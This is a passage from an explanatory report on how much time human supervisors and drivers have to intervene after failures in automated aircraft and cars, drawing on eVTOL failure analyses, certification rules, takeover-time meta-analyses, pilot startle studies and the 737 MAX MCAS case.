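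Hartman and colleagues calculated whether their air taxi could still hover with each of four motors stopped in turn. In the baseline design, the motors already exceeded their continuous torque limit in normal hover. A version with motors sized to support 1.35 times its weight could hover normally but would have needed impossibly high motor speeds after a failure. With motors sized for 1.5 times its weight and different gearing, hover with one failed motor looked feasible, but some motors would be so heavily loaded that they might overheat, so the flight would have to be short. The more powerful motors also made the aircraft heavier.

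These calculations cover an aircraft that has already regained its balance, and they leave out partial failures and motors stuck at one setting. *Rotor Failure Analysis on Winged-eVTOL Aircraft in Hover* (2026) notes that most earlier studies examined whether the aircraft remained controllable, and that the effects on motor loads and total power were relatively unexplored. Having eight motors does not protect an aircraft against every kind of damage. *Propeller Blade Failure Caused Vertical eVTOL Crash* (Aviation Week) reports that an eight-motor prototype from Vertical Aerospace crashed when a propeller failed during an uncrewed test of flight with one motor inoperative.

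### Transition to wing-borne flight

As an eVTOL accelerates after take-off, its wing gradually takes over from the rotors. Lift grows with the square of speed. At half the lowest speed at which the wing can carry the whole aircraft, it carries only a quarter of the weight. If *V* is the current speed and *V₀* that lowest speed, the downward acceleration after all the lifting rotors stop is at least

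*a = g(1 − (V/V₀)²)*

From 30 metres, this gives 2.9 seconds before impact at half of *V₀*, 3.5 seconds at 70% and 5.7 seconds at 90%, compared with 2.5 seconds in hover. The wing therefore adds little time until the transition is almost complete. The force from rudders and other control surfaces also grows with the square of speed, so early in the transition they can't replace much of the control lost with a rotor. If a separate propeller still works, the aircraft may be able to accelerate out of danger, but it needs height to do so.

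If an aircraft cannot stay level in transition after a serious loss of thrust, the FAA's powered-lift criteria call for its manufacturer to determine the total height it loses, for every combination of weight, altitude and temperature. A remote supervisor's software could use that figure to calculate whether the aircraft can continue or land at a given moment. A person would have too little time to work this out.

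The same fault can be much milder once the wing carries the aircraft. *Design, Modeling and Control for a Tilt-rotor VTOL UAV* (2022) shows that losing one motor sharply reduces the forces and turning moments that a small tilt-rotor can produce, in both hover and cruise. In *VTOL Failure Detection and Recovery by Utilizing Redundancy* (2022), an aircraft kept to a straight route after a motor failure in cruise when its controller had information about the failure. Without that information, the aircraft strayed far from its path, but straying at cruise height leaves more time for a correction than falling out of a hover.

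### What regulators require after a failure

Certification rules require air taxis to remain controllable after a failure, so an emergency that would otherwise be over in seconds can last minutes. The European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA) sets requirements for aircraft carrying up to nine passengers in its *Special Condition for small-category VTOL-capable aircraft* (2024). The FAA's criteria cover battery-powered aircraft with up to six passenger seats. Both sets of rules define two levels of performance.

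| Approval | What the aircraft must be capable of after a failure |
|---|---|
| EASA, Category Enhanced | Continued controlled flight and a landing at a vertiport |
| EASA, Category Basic | A controlled landing, possibly with some damage |
| FAA, increased performance | A climb to a safe height and level flight to the destination, a diversion site or the point of departure |
| FAA, essential performance | Controlled flight and an unscheduled landing, with no guaranteed climb |

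In Europe, an aircraft needs Category Enhanced approval to carry paying passengers or fly over congested areas. EASA's standard for this category is "continued safe flight and landing", which must not depend on exceptional piloting skill or strength. EASA's *Proposed Means of Compliance with the Special condition VTOL* includes a related requirement for the category that no single failure have a catastrophic effect.

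The height at which the failure occurs still matters. Under the FAA's essential level, the aircraft must be able to abandon a take-off and land safely from any point up to 50 feet (15 metres). A fall from that height without thrust takes 1.7 seconds, so the aircraft must have enough thrust left to land, and its controls must apply that thrust at once. Under the increased level, the manufacturer chooses a decision point, and the aircraft must be able to land if the failure comes before that point or continue the climb if it comes after. EASA's guidance on take-off paths lets manufacturers place this point below the top of the vertical climb if the aircraft could not safely return from higher up.

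When an aircraft loses more power than it can spare, the FAA requires a controlled emergency landing by gliding, autorotation or an equivalent means, in which the pilot can choose the direction and area of touchdown. Shubert suggests that an aircraft without autorotation might meet this requirement when its battery runs low if software starts a descent at partial power early enough to save energy for control and landing. This would not help after a sudden and total loss of power in hover, because no energy would be left.

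*Battery-Electric Powertrain System Design for the HorizonUAM Multirotor Air Taxi Concept* (2023) compares earlier safety analyses with the European limit of one catastrophic event in a billion flight hours. One of them, by Darmstadt and colleagues (2019), estimated propulsion failure rates for four air taxi layouts. The quadcopter had the highest rate, about one failure in 1,250 flight hours. Not every such failure would be catastrophic. The estimate for catastrophic events was about one in 57,000 hours without shafts linking the four rotor drives and one in 560 million with them. These are engineering estimates, but the difference suggests that design can make it very rare for an emergency to unfold too fast for a supervisor to step in. EASA's requirements do not cover delivery drones that carry nobody, and a delivery quadcopter may have no spare motor.

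### Failures that leave minutes

An engine failure at cruise height usually leaves much more time. Suppose a single-engine cargo aeroplane loses engine power 3,000 metres above the ground and glides at 50 metres per second, descending one metre for every ten it travels. It can stay in the air for ten minutes and travel 30 kilometres.

The intervention deadline may still come early. If the only suitable runway is 20 kilometres behind the aeroplane, every second of delay adds 50 metres to the way back and takes 50 metres off the remaining range. The supervisor must order the turn at a time *t* that satisfies

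*20,000 + 50t ≤ 30,000 − 50t*

which gives 100 seconds, ignoring wind and the height lost in the turn. That is enough for most people to read an alert and choose a runway, if the autopilot holds a good gliding speed in the meantime. Had the runway been straight ahead, there would be much less hurry.

An emergency can also develop quickly in fixed-wing flight. NASA's experimental X-57 design had electric motors at its wingtips, and *Mitigation of High Lateral Asymmetry Rates* describes piloted simulations in which one of them stopped while at full power. Because the remaining motor was far from the centreline, its thrust could swing the aircraft dangerously. As with a lost rotor in hover, a person or an automatic system has to correct the imbalance before managing the glide.

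Designers can also build in reserve power. The air taxi concept that Hartman and colleagues used normally draws its power from a turbine, but its battery is sized for 20 nautical miles of cruise and 3 minutes of hover if the turbine or generator fails. At a cruise speed of 100 knots, that gives 15 minutes in total.

A battery runs down predictably, but the time left depends on how the aircraft flies. A drone with 100 watt-hours left can hover for six minutes at 1,000 watts. If it needs two of those minutes to descend and land, the supervisor has four minutes to choose a site. If the drone also has a wing and cruises on 300 watts, it can fly for about 13 minutes and still keep enough charge to land. An inaccurate charge reading, a cold battery or a headwind shortens these times.

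An overheating battery is harder to predict because, in thermal runaway, heat speeds up the reactions that produce more heat. Suppose a battery is 20 degrees below its limit and warming by 2 degrees a minute. At a constant rate, it would reach the limit in ten minutes. If the rate doubles with every 10 degrees of warming, it would take less than five and a half minutes. Shubert wants software to predict the power available during thermal runaway but gives no times, which would vary with the cells and their casing. The supervisor should therefore order a landing at the first credible sign rather than wait for a second reading. Once the battery can no longer power the motors, the fall times for hover apply again.

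After losing satellite navigation, an aircraft can usually stay level and hold its height, but its position estimate begins to drift. If its sensors misjudge horizontal acceleration by a constant amount *b*, the position error after time *t* is *½bt²*. An error of 0.02 metres per second squared, which a misjudged tilt of just over 0.1 degrees can cause, puts the estimate off by 5 metres after 22 seconds and 300 metres after almost three minutes. A supervisor therefore has a few minutes to reroute a drone flying over open country, but perhaps only 20 seconds if it is hovering between buildings. A camera that tracks the ground can slow the drift considerably, though not in fog or over smooth water.

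## Driving experiments on how long people take to regain control

If a drone loses satellite navigation between buildings, its supervisor may have only 20 seconds to act. Researchers have run well over a hundred experiments with automated cars, most of them since 2015, to measure how quickly people respond after a period of automation.

Engineers grade driving automation from level 0 to level 5. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must keep watching the road. At level 3, the driver may look away, and the car issues a takeover request when it meets something it cannot handle. The experiments focus on levels 2 and 3 because both still rely on a person to step in.

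### The standard experiment

Soares, Lobo and colleagues (2021), in *Takeover performance evaluation using driving simulation*, reviewed 36 simulator studies and found no single protocol, although most of the studies have much in common. A volunteer sits in a simulator, which may be a desktop screen or a complete car body on a moving platform. After a few minutes of practice, the simulated car drives itself while the volunteer does something distracting, which in 16 of the studies was a game. Then a tone, voice, light or vibration signals the volunteer to take over and brake or steer around a hazard a few seconds ahead, such as two crashed cars blocking the lane.

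Takeover time runs from when the car asks the driver to take control until the driver's first deliberate control input. Many researchers record that input when the steering wheel has turned by 2 degrees or the brake pedal has moved by 10%. If the car makes no request, they measure from when the hazard becomes visible.

The time budget in these experiments usually runs from the takeover request to the moment when the car would hit the obstacle, so it has to cover the manoeuvre as well as the driver's response. A common budget is seven seconds, in which a car at 120 kilometres per hour travels 233 metres. A driver who takes 2.9 seconds to respond uses up 97 metres and has 137 metres left in which to stop or change lanes. Takeover time includes noticing the request and choosing a first action, but not the manoeuvre, and a short takeover time does not mean that the driver chose well.

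### Average times and what changes them

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies covering 4,556 participants. The studies supplied 520 average takeover times, one for each group of drivers under each set of conditions. These averages had a mean of 2.72 seconds, a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds and a range of 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Individual drivers varied more than this range suggests, because each value is an average.

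The shortest and longest times come from very different tasks. In one experiment, drivers had to brake when a bright red stop sign appeared, and they took 0.87 seconds on average. In another, the car started a 60-second countdown, and the drivers took over after 19.8 seconds on average.

Zhang and colleagues first compared pairs of conditions within the same study, such as drivers with and without a phone in their hands. This can show cause and effect, because the rest of the experiment stays the same, but often only a few studies tested a given pair. They then looked for correlations across all 520 averages, which uses far more data but cannot separate factors that tend to occur together. Finally, they fitted a statistical model that estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others constant and allowing for differences between studies.

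| Change | Pairs within a study | Averages across all studies | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| More time or less urgency | 1.35 s slower | 2.25 s at high urgency, 3.95 s at low | from 2.15 s to 3.43 s |
| Holding a device | 1.33 s slower | 2.54 s without, 3.61 s with | from 2.15 s to 2.71 s |
| Visual task | 0.29 s slower (hands free) | 2.49 s without, 2.89 s with | from 1.95 s to 2.15 s |
| Sound in the alert | 1.41 s faster than a visual alert alone | 2.33 s without, 2.80 s with | from 2.66 s to 2.15 s |
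| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 s faster | not compared | not compared |

The 2.15-second figure is the model's prediction for a common set-up: a level 3 car, an urgent hazard, an alert with sound, a visual task on a fixed screen and no other traffic to consider.

One method would not have been enough to judge the effect of sound. Across all studies, drivers who heard an alert were slower than those who did not, but sound made drivers faster in the paired comparisons and in the model. Studies with sound more often involved level 3 cars, whose drivers tend to respond more slowly anyway, and this probably hid the benefit. The paired result for sound comes from five studies or fewer. Vibration gave the same advantage over a purely visual alert, also in only a few studies.

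Holding a device delays drivers in regaining control much more than looking at a fixed screen does. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment in which drivers took longer to move their arms from the other task to the controls than to perceive and process the takeover request, so a better warning could remove only part of their delay.

Experience also had a large effect. Drivers were about a second faster the second time they took over, and about half a second faster if they could anticipate the request from a regular schedule or from the traffic and weather. Drivers who had closed their eyes beforehand took 1.19 seconds longer than those who stayed alert with no other task, although few studies tested this.

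### Why the slowest drivers lose most

Researchers reported both the mean and the standard deviation for 397 of the conditions. The two had a correlation of 0.82, so conditions that slow the average driver also tend to make times vary more between drivers.

One explanation is that a distraction multiplies each driver's time instead of adding the same delay to everyone's. Suppose four drivers take 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 4 seconds, an average of 2.5. If a distraction makes each of them 60% slower, they take 2.4, 3.2, 4 and 6.4 seconds, an average of 4. The average rises by 1.5 seconds, but the slowest driver needs 2.4 seconds more. If a designer compensates by sending the alert 1.5 seconds earlier, that driver is still 0.9 seconds short.

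In the model that Zhang and colleagues fitted to group averages, low urgency multiplies the predicted time by about 1.6 and a handheld device multiplies it by about 1.26, so together they raise it from 2.15 seconds to 4.3. The data do not show whether these effects also multiply for individual drivers, because most studies published only averages and standard deviations.

Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles to find out how much time a car should give its driver to take back control. The takeover times they collected have a long tail of slow responses. In one experiment, the median was 3.5 seconds, but the fastest driver took 1.4 seconds and the slowest took 6.7.

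### People who have more time take more time

Mean takeover time depends partly on what drivers choose to do, so it is not purely a measure of ability, as the time a drone needs to climb 30 metres is. A driver with time to spare may check the mirrors, adjust the seat and finish reading a sentence before touching the wheel. Zhang and colleagues therefore distinguish the ability to take over quickly from the motivation to do so.

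Zhang and colleagues found no clear effect of age on takeover time in either the paired comparisons or the model, even though older people have slower simple reactions and some studies compared groups in their twenties and seventies. They suggest that older drivers may compensate by driving more cautiously and getting less absorbed in other tasks.

Eriksson, Banks and Stanton (2017), in *Transition to Manual*, measured how long drivers took to resume control when there was no urgency. In a simulator, 26 drivers travelled along a motorway at 70 miles per hour. Every 30 to 45 seconds, a voice and a visual signal prompted them either to resume control or to hand it back to the automation. There was no hazard ahead, and the drivers were told to comply only when they felt it was safe. Their median time to resume control was 4.56 seconds, with a range of 1.97 to 25.75 seconds. The slowest response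 shows how long a person may take without urgency, even with frequent requests, but not that the driver needed that long.

In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) compared drivers who monitored the system with drivers who read a newspaper, again without time pressure. The drivers who read responded more slowly, and their response times varied more.

However, drivers do not use all the extra time they receive. The table shows six experiments, taken from the review by Liang and colleagues, in which researchers tested more than one time budget. The last column is the budget minus the mean takeover time.

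| Speed (km/h) | Time budgets (s) | Mean takeover times (s) | Time left (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 5, 7 | 2.10, 2.89 | 2.9, 4.1 |
| 110 | 4, 8 | 2.28, 2.80 | 1.7, 5.2 |
| 97 | 4, 7 | 1.75, 1.79 | 2.3, 5.2 |
| 72 | 4.5, 7.5 | 2.07, 1.91 | 2.4, 5.6 |
| 64 | 5, 8, 10 | 2.05, 2.45, 2.60 | 3.0, 5.6, 7.4 |
| 60 | 3, 7, 11, 15 | 2.07, 2.98, 3.47, 3.08 | 0.9, 4.0, 7.5, 11.9 |

At 120 kilometres per hour, drivers given two more seconds of warning took 0.8 seconds longer to respond, which still left them 1.2 seconds more for the manoeuvre. In the other experiments, an even larger share of the extra warning time was left for the manoeuvre. An earlier alert therefore helps, even though the measured response time is longer.

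Part of the relationship may come from the way researchers calculate the mean. A driver who hits the obstacle without responding has no takeover time, and Zhang and colleagues warn that studies leave such drivers out of the average. If five drivers need 2, 2.5, 3, 4 and 6 seconds, and the time budget is long enough for all of them to respond, their mean is 3.5 seconds. With a budget of 5 seconds, the slowest driver crashes before responding, and the mean of the other four is 2.9 seconds, even though none of them responded any faster.

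The average of 2.25 seconds in urgent conditions is a better guide to an emergency than the overall average of 2.72 seconds, because the drivers had a reason to hurry. But it comes largely from people who had practised and who responded in time, so it is closer to a good response time than to one that is safe to plan around.

### Fast responses are not always good ones

Even if drivers respond faster under pressure, a short time budget may make their takeovers less safe. Zhang and colleagues point to several studies in which drivers with little time or a high mental workload responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard. An earlier review that they summarise judged less than 7 seconds too little for a fully distracted driver. Even 7 seconds may be too short. Liang and colleagues cite an experiment in which drivers given that long still had poor situation awareness.

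Drivers can also respond promptly but poorly. *Literature Review of Handover Issues*, from the British driverless car project Venturer, describes a 2009 experiment by Merat and Jamson in which drivers reacted to the handover signal at once but braked less effectively than when driving manually. The review attributes this to reduced situation awareness.

Liang and colleagues propose to plan for this by adding a buffer to the time that a driver is likely to need:

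*time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer*

Across ten studies, Liang and colleagues subtracted the typical takeover time from the time budget that each study recommended. This left an average buffer of 6.00 seconds, compared with an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds. On this estimate, the driver's first input should come less than a third of the way through the budget. The estimate is rough because the studies used different standards for success and could recommend only budgets they had tested. For three studies, Liang and colleagues also had to use the midpoint of a range of takeover times.

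The buffer has to cover slow drivers as well as the manoeuvre. In the experiment with takeover times from 1.4 to 6.7 seconds, the recommended budget was 10 seconds. The median driver had 6.5 seconds left after the first input, and the slowest had 3.3. Other researchers tested buffers of 3, 4, 5 and 6 seconds and found that they needed at least 4 to keep the collision rate below their chosen limit. By that standard, the slowest driver in the first experiment would have had too little time, even though the budget was almost three times the median response time.

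Liang and colleagues also think that a time budget can be too long, because a driver who sees no danger may take an early request for a false alarm and ignore it. They describe the relationship between budget and outcome as an inverted U, but have not fitted a curve to data. The best budget depends on what counts as a good outcome. In one study, 10 seconds was accepted as both safe and efficient, while older drivers in another preferred 45 seconds to 15.

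Zhang and colleagues propose a car that predicts how long its driver will need to take over and times the request accordingly. Cameras could check whether the driver is looking at the road, and sensors could detect hands on the wheel. But the car can send an earlier request only if it has already detected the hazard, so they recommend sensors with a longer range.

### Steering and attention settle later

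Merat, Jamson and colleagues followed drivers for a minute after the automation switched off (*Transition to manual*, 2014). They used a moving simulator with a complete car inside a projection dome. Of the 46 people who took part, the analysis covers 37, aged 28 to 67. All had driven the simulated automated car in earlier studies.

Each drive covered 88 kilometres of motorway. In one version, the automation switched off after every six minutes of use, so the drivers could expect it. In the other, it switched off when an eye tracker detected that the driver had looked away from the centre of the road for 10 seconds or more. The driver then steered for at least a minute before the automation came back on. Merat and colleagues compared the first handover in each drive and divided the following minute into five-second intervals. They measured where the driver looked, how much the car wandered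 in its lane and how many quick steering corrections the driver made.

The drivers made few corrections in the first 10 seconds after the handover. The number then rose sharply and the car wandered more, with no statistically significant difference in wandering between the two versions. In both, steering settled only 35 to 40 seconds after the handover. When the automation had switched off because the driver was looking elsewhere, attention to the road also remained erratic for up to 40 seconds. These drivers slowed down more, to an average minimum of 26.5 metres per second, compared with 29.5 after the predictable handovers.

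These handovers involved no obstacle, so the 40 seconds is not a measure of how long a driver needs to avoid one. The automation also left the car in the middle of its lane on a road with gentle curves, so drivers may have steered little in the first 10 seconds partly because there was little to correct. All the drivers had just come out of automation, so the experiment does not show how much their steering would have varied after a long spell of manual driving.

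The result shows that the time of a driver's first input is a poor guide to when the driver is back in full control. A driver who touches the wheel after 3 seconds may still be overcorrecting half a minute later, so a second hazard in that period could occur before the driver has fully recovered. It is unclear how far this applies to a supervisor who selects commands instead of steering.

### Practised drivers in simulators

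Only 5 of the 129 studies in the meta-analysis used real cars. People may respond less urgently in a simulator because they cannot get hurt, and the comparison by Eriksson and colleagues at first seems to confirm this. They also tested 12 people in a Tesla on public motorways, who resumed control after a median of 3.08 seconds, about a second and a half faster than the simulator drivers. The slowest response was 15.41 seconds.

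But besides facing different risks, the two groups differed in training, supervision and controls. The motorway drivers had extra training and a safety driver beside them. They could take over by braking or steering, whereas the simulator drivers had to press a button on a touch screen, which may account for some of the difference in takeover times. Soares and colleagues found shorter takeover times in simple experiments with basic simulators and no distracting task. Zhang and colleagues found that simulator quality had no significant effect once they had allowed for other factors.

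Company records from real roads contain even shorter times. Liang and colleagues cite 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, averaging 1.14 seconds. Google reported 0.84 seconds for its test drivers, according to Eriksson and colleagues. These drivers were professionals whose job was to watch for failures, so the figure shows how quickly an alert person can respond, not someone who has spent a long time doing something else.

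Practice also shortens the average takeover times in these experiments. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people drove under several conditions, and drivers get faster with repeated takeovers. A driver whose car fails for the first time in months is more like a participant at the first takeover, except that no researcher has just explained that the automation will hand back control. The sessions were also short. The motorway drive in the Tesla took about 20 minutes, and the 88-kilometre drive in the experiment by Merat and colleagues would take about 47 minutes at 70 miles per hour. Zhang and colleagues could not analyse the effects of drowsiness or of time spent in automated driving, because many studies did not record them.

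Many studies measured only how fast people responded. All 36 in the review by Soares and colleagues reported takeover times, but only eight reported how often drivers crashed.

The rarest slow responses are the hardest to measure. Many of the studies had about 20 participants. If one driver in a hundred fails to respond, perhaps after falling asleep, and each participant is asked to take over once, 82% of studies that size will record no failures. Zhang and colleagues decline to recommend a safe time budget because accidents may come from delays so long that only one response in 100,000 is slower. Even if all 4,556 participants had been asked to take over once under identical conditions, there would be a 96% chance that no response would be that slow.

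## Flight-simulator experiments on startle and surprise

The drivers in the takeover experiments usually knew that the automation would hand back control at some point. A pilot whose engine fails may have flown for years without such a failure. Several research teams have therefore compared how trained pilots handle expected and unexpected failures in simulators.

### Two reactions

Startle is a reflex to a sudden, intense stimulus, such as a bang or a lurch of the aircraft. Surprise is a mismatch between what a person expects and what they perceive. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle, and surprise effects* (Diarra, Marchitto and colleagues, 2023) reports that startle makes the facial muscles twitch after about 14 milliseconds. It then disrupts simple movements for about 3 seconds and complex ones for up to 10, and it can impair thinking for 30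 to 60 seconds. If the person judges the threat to be real, the reflex develops into a longer stress response.

Surprise mainly delays understanding. *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (Landman, Groen and colleagues, 2017) explains that people interpret events through a frame, a set of linked knowledge and procedures that fits the situation they believe they are in. When events no longer fit the frame, people must find another before they can choose the right action. This takes effort, and stress makes it harder. A pilot may also settle on the wrong frame and act on it immediately.

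Startle and surprise can each occur alone. People flinch at a loud noise even after a warning, while a subtle failure of the automation can surprise a pilot without startling them. Diarra and colleagues cite 902 reports of surprise and 134 of startle in a US database of aviation incidents from 1994 to 2013. They also say that most surprises in flight have no effect on the outcome.

### The same stall, expected and unexpected

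Landman and colleagues gave 20 airline pilots the same stall twice in a moving simulator. In a stall, the wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift, so the pilot must lower the nose. The pilots averaged almost 7,000 flight hours. Just before the test, they practised recovering from eight upsets, including four stalls, and repeated the last one until they got it right.

In the test, a tailwind cut the airspeed by 75 knots in 5 seconds while the simulator adjusted the trim to raise the nose without the pilots' knowledge. In one run, the pilots knew a stall would come when they crossed a landmark. In the other, they believed a new part of the session, on motion illusions, had begun, and they were looking down at a motion sickness scale beside the throttles when the stall started. Half the pilots did the surprise run first.

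The pilots made their first control input an average of 2.02 seconds after the tailwind began when they expected the stall, and 4.12 seconds after it began when they did not. The standard deviation rose only from 0.92 to 1.08 seconds. In the driving studies, by contrast, conditions that slowed the average driver also tended to make response times vary more. But twenty pilots are too few to reveal rare, very slow responses. Part of the extra two seconds probably came from pilots looking away from the instruments.

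Surprise also affected what the pilots did. The table shows how many of the 20 met each of four criteria based on the standard recovery procedure.

| Recovery step | Stall expected | Stall unexpected |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnect the automatic throttle first | 11 | 6 |
| Start by lowering the nose | 16 | 6 |
| Keep the nose down firmly and long enough | 10 | 5 |
| Use the trim to help lower the nose | 9 | 3 |

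Fourteen pilots met fewer criteria when surprised, and none met more. They had practised the procedure minutes earlier, so they are unlikely to have forgotten it. All of them still recovered, and they lost an average of only 185 feet more height (1,693 feet instead of 1,508), though that difference would matter much more close to the ground.

### Practised and unpractised emergencies

Pilots can also struggle when a familiar emergency occurs in an unfamiliar way. Casner, Geven and Williams tested 18 active Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator, according to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), an article from the researchers' professional society. The pilots faced a stall, a sudden change of wind near the ground and an engine failure on take-off. All 18 responded correctly when these emergencies happened as they do in training. When the circumstances differed, the pilots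 often struggled or made critical errors, and Diarra and colleagues report that they also took longer to respond.

Geven's explanation is that routine drills don't teach pilots to recognise an emergency in its many forms. Landman and colleagues point out that the researchers did not report checking whether the pilots were surprised. The experiment therefore shows that performance in familiar drills can overstate a pilot's ability, but it doesn't separate the effects of surprise and lack of practice.

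Kinney and O'Hare, whose work Diarra and colleagues summarise, compared expected and unexpected engine failures in an experiment with 22 pilots. No pilot crashed when the failure was expected, but 45.5% crashed or attempted to land on water when it was unexpected. During the unexpected failure, pilots also scanned their instruments less and their hearts beat about nine beats per minute faster, although the experimenters added no loud noise or other distraction. The outcome was far worse than in the stall experiment, perhaps because a pilot without an engine must also choose where to land. With so few participants, the exact crash rate is uncertain.

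### Separating startle from surprise

To test startle, Martin and colleagues had 18 pilots fly two approaches by hand in weather too poor for a landing. Each pilot was supposed to stop descending at a set height and climb away. On the first approach, a cargo fire bell rang, followed by a loud bang. A third of the pilots then performed worse, with some beginning the climb late and some continuing an unstable approach. Others recovered quickly. The startling approach always came first, so practice may explain part of the improvement on the second.

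According to the abstract of *A Flight Simulator Study of the Impairment Effects of Startle on Pilots*, startle causes a stronger stress response when it occurs under threat, particularly if the threat persists. In an earlier article, *Pathological Reactions*, Martin, Murray and Bates (2013) noted that some airline pilots in real emergencies had responded inappropriately or failed to respond in time.

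A more recent paper, *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* (Chen, Landman and colleagues, 2026), measured both reactions in the same pilots. Twenty-six professional pilots flew a simulated light twin-engine aircraft through eight scenarios, including an engine failure, a lightning strike, shifting cargo, a blank main display, and a normal take-off and landing. During each scenario, the pilots heard a series of numbers and had to click a button once for odd numbers and twice for even ones. Slower clicks meant that they had less attention to spare.

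The pilots then rated their startle and surprise on scales from 1 to 5. Clicks were 49 milliseconds slower for each extra point of startle, or about a fifth of a second across the whole scale. Surprise had no significant effect of its own. After adjustment for both ratings, clicks were still 257 milliseconds slower during the engine failure than during a normal take-off. The slowing lasted throughout the 28 seconds of measurement in the three scenarios where pilots had to correct the aircraft's movement, but soon faded after the lightning strike and the display failure.

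Handling the emergency therefore seems to have taken more attention than the startle. The two-second delay in the stall experiment is consistent with this, because the clicks did not measure how quickly pilots responded to the failure. Chen, Landman and colleagues suggest that their events may have been too simple to require much rethinking, and that startle was probably weaker than in a real emergency because the pilots knew they were safe.

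### What training can change

Casner recommends practising emergencies in different forms and sometimes without warning. Some evidence suggests that training helps. In a study by Gillen, described by the Flight Safety Foundation, crews with targeted training performed equally well in a high-altitude and a low-altitude emergency. Identifying the problem mattered most for success at high altitude, and managing time was important at low altitude. The training was meant to help crews through the period of impaired thinking, and Gillen did not expect it to eliminate startle.

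Training for speed may not improve every part of the response. In Landman (2023), one group of pilots brought about a stall themselves and felt it develop, while another group started in a paused emergency and had to recover immediately. In a later surprise test, the first group lowered the nose less aggressively but felt more time pressure. They also recognised the signs of a stall somewhat better, although this difference fell just short of statistical significance. Landman concluded that pilots benefit from experiencing how a stall develops, even if this delays the recovery in training.

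Experience may help too. In the experiment with spoken numbers, pilots with more flight hours slowed down less, but so did older pilots, and the effects of age and experience are hard to separate. Other methods teach pilots to manage their own reactions. Vlaskamp, Landman and colleagues interviewed ten airline pilots about one such method in *Airline Pilots’ Perceived Operational Benefit of a Startle and Surprise Management Method*. The interviews show how useful the pilots found the method, but not how much time it saves.

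No training programme can cover every failure. Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022) argue in *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events* that advanced aircraft have too many possible states for checklists to include them all. A study for EASA warns that startled or surprised pilots may abandon even a well-learned procedure for the first thing that comes to mind.

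### Reaction times in certification

To certify an aircraft, its manufacturer must show that failures are rare or mild enough. If the safety case relies on the pilot, it also needs an assumption about the pilot's response. A simple one is a fixed delay, made up of the time to recognise the failure and the time to react. Suppose a faulty autopilot rolls an aircraft at 5 degrees per second. If the pilot acts after 3 seconds, the aircraft has tilted 15 degrees, which is easy to correct. After 12 seconds, it has tilted 60 degrees. The same fault can therefore look minor or dangerous depending on the assumed delay.

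The delay also depends on how hard the decision is. Aviation Week's *Handling Surprises In The Real World* notes that performance figures for abandoning a take-off are based mainly on engine failure, which pilots practise repeatedly. A burst tyre at high speed may produce noises and vibrations pilots have never experienced, and the choice between stopping and continuing is more complex. Delays measured in practised engine failures could therefore underestimate the delay after a burst tyre.

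The Boeing 737 MAX showed what can happen when such an assumption is wrong. Its flight-control software, MCAS, automatically lowered the nose when a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), examined how Boeing had assessed the risk of MCAS activating when it should not. FAA guidance let Boeing assume that pilots would take "immediate action" to relieve the forces on the controls. The passage the NTSB quotes gives no time in seconds but treats those forces as lasting no significant time.

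Boeing also assumed that pilots would readily recognise the problem and follow a memorised procedure. It tested the failure in a simulator by moving the stabiliser, the adjustable part of the tail, as MCAS would. But it did not simulate the faulty sensor that could trigger MCAS, or the warnings the sensor would set off. Boeing classified the hazard as "major", two levels below "catastrophic".

In October 2018, a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight. The captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and the two pilots' speed and height readings disagreed. MCAS lowered the nose more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each movement until the last few, which they countered only partly. The aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board. On the aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had faced the same fault, switched off the electric trim and landed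 safely.

Nine days after the crash, the FAA ordered an addition to the flight manual that described the signs of the fault and told pilots to switch off the electric trim and leave it off. In March 2019, the same kind of failure occurred on an Ethiopian Airlines flight. The captain began to trim the nose back up about 12 seconds after MCAS started moving the stabiliser, and about 3 seconds after that 9-second movement ended. He may have pulled on the column sooner, so trimming may not have been his first response. But re-trimming was one of the actions the guidance had assumed would be immediate.

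The Ethiopian crew then discussed the cutout switches, and the flight data suggest that they used them. This was a correct action from the checklist, but it was not enough, partly because the aircraft was already so badly out of trim that they had to keep pulling on the controls. Shortly before the crash, which killed all 157 people on board, the electric trim appears to have been on again, and MCAS lowered the nose once more.

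The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous warnings would affect pilots. It recommended that the FAA require manufacturers to reassess their assumptions about pilots for the 737 MAX and other US-certified airliners, accounting for every warning a failure could cause. It also called for better methods to test those assumptions, and for systems that show crews which action to take first. By then, Boeing had developed an MCAS update with more layers of protection. According to HeraldNet, the FAA said it would review the recommendations. HeraldNet also reported a suggestion that regular airline pilots join highly experienced test pilots in tests.

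The choice of pilots could affect the result. Zheng, Lu and colleagues (2023) compared test pilots with airline pilots in *Test pilot and airline pilot differences in facing unexpected events* and concluded that airline pilots in particular need to practise manual flying.

### Startle and surprise on the ground

None of these experiments tested remote pilots, so applying them to a supervisor on the ground requires some inference. The closest is a simulated air traffic control experiment by Thackray and Touchstone, which Diarra and colleagues describe. Participants watched a radar display and heard either a very loud noise or a quieter one that was surprising but not startling. Those who heard the loud noise responded more slowly and made more errors.

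A loud alarm can therefore startle someone sitting safely at a desk. But a supervisor doesn't feel the aircraft lurch and is in no personal danger, so the stress response may be weaker and shorter than a pilot's. Chen, Landman and colleagues cite a laboratory experiment in which startle did not impair performance, and they suggest that perceiving no threat helped participants recover. An air taxi's supervisor may still be frightened for its passengers.

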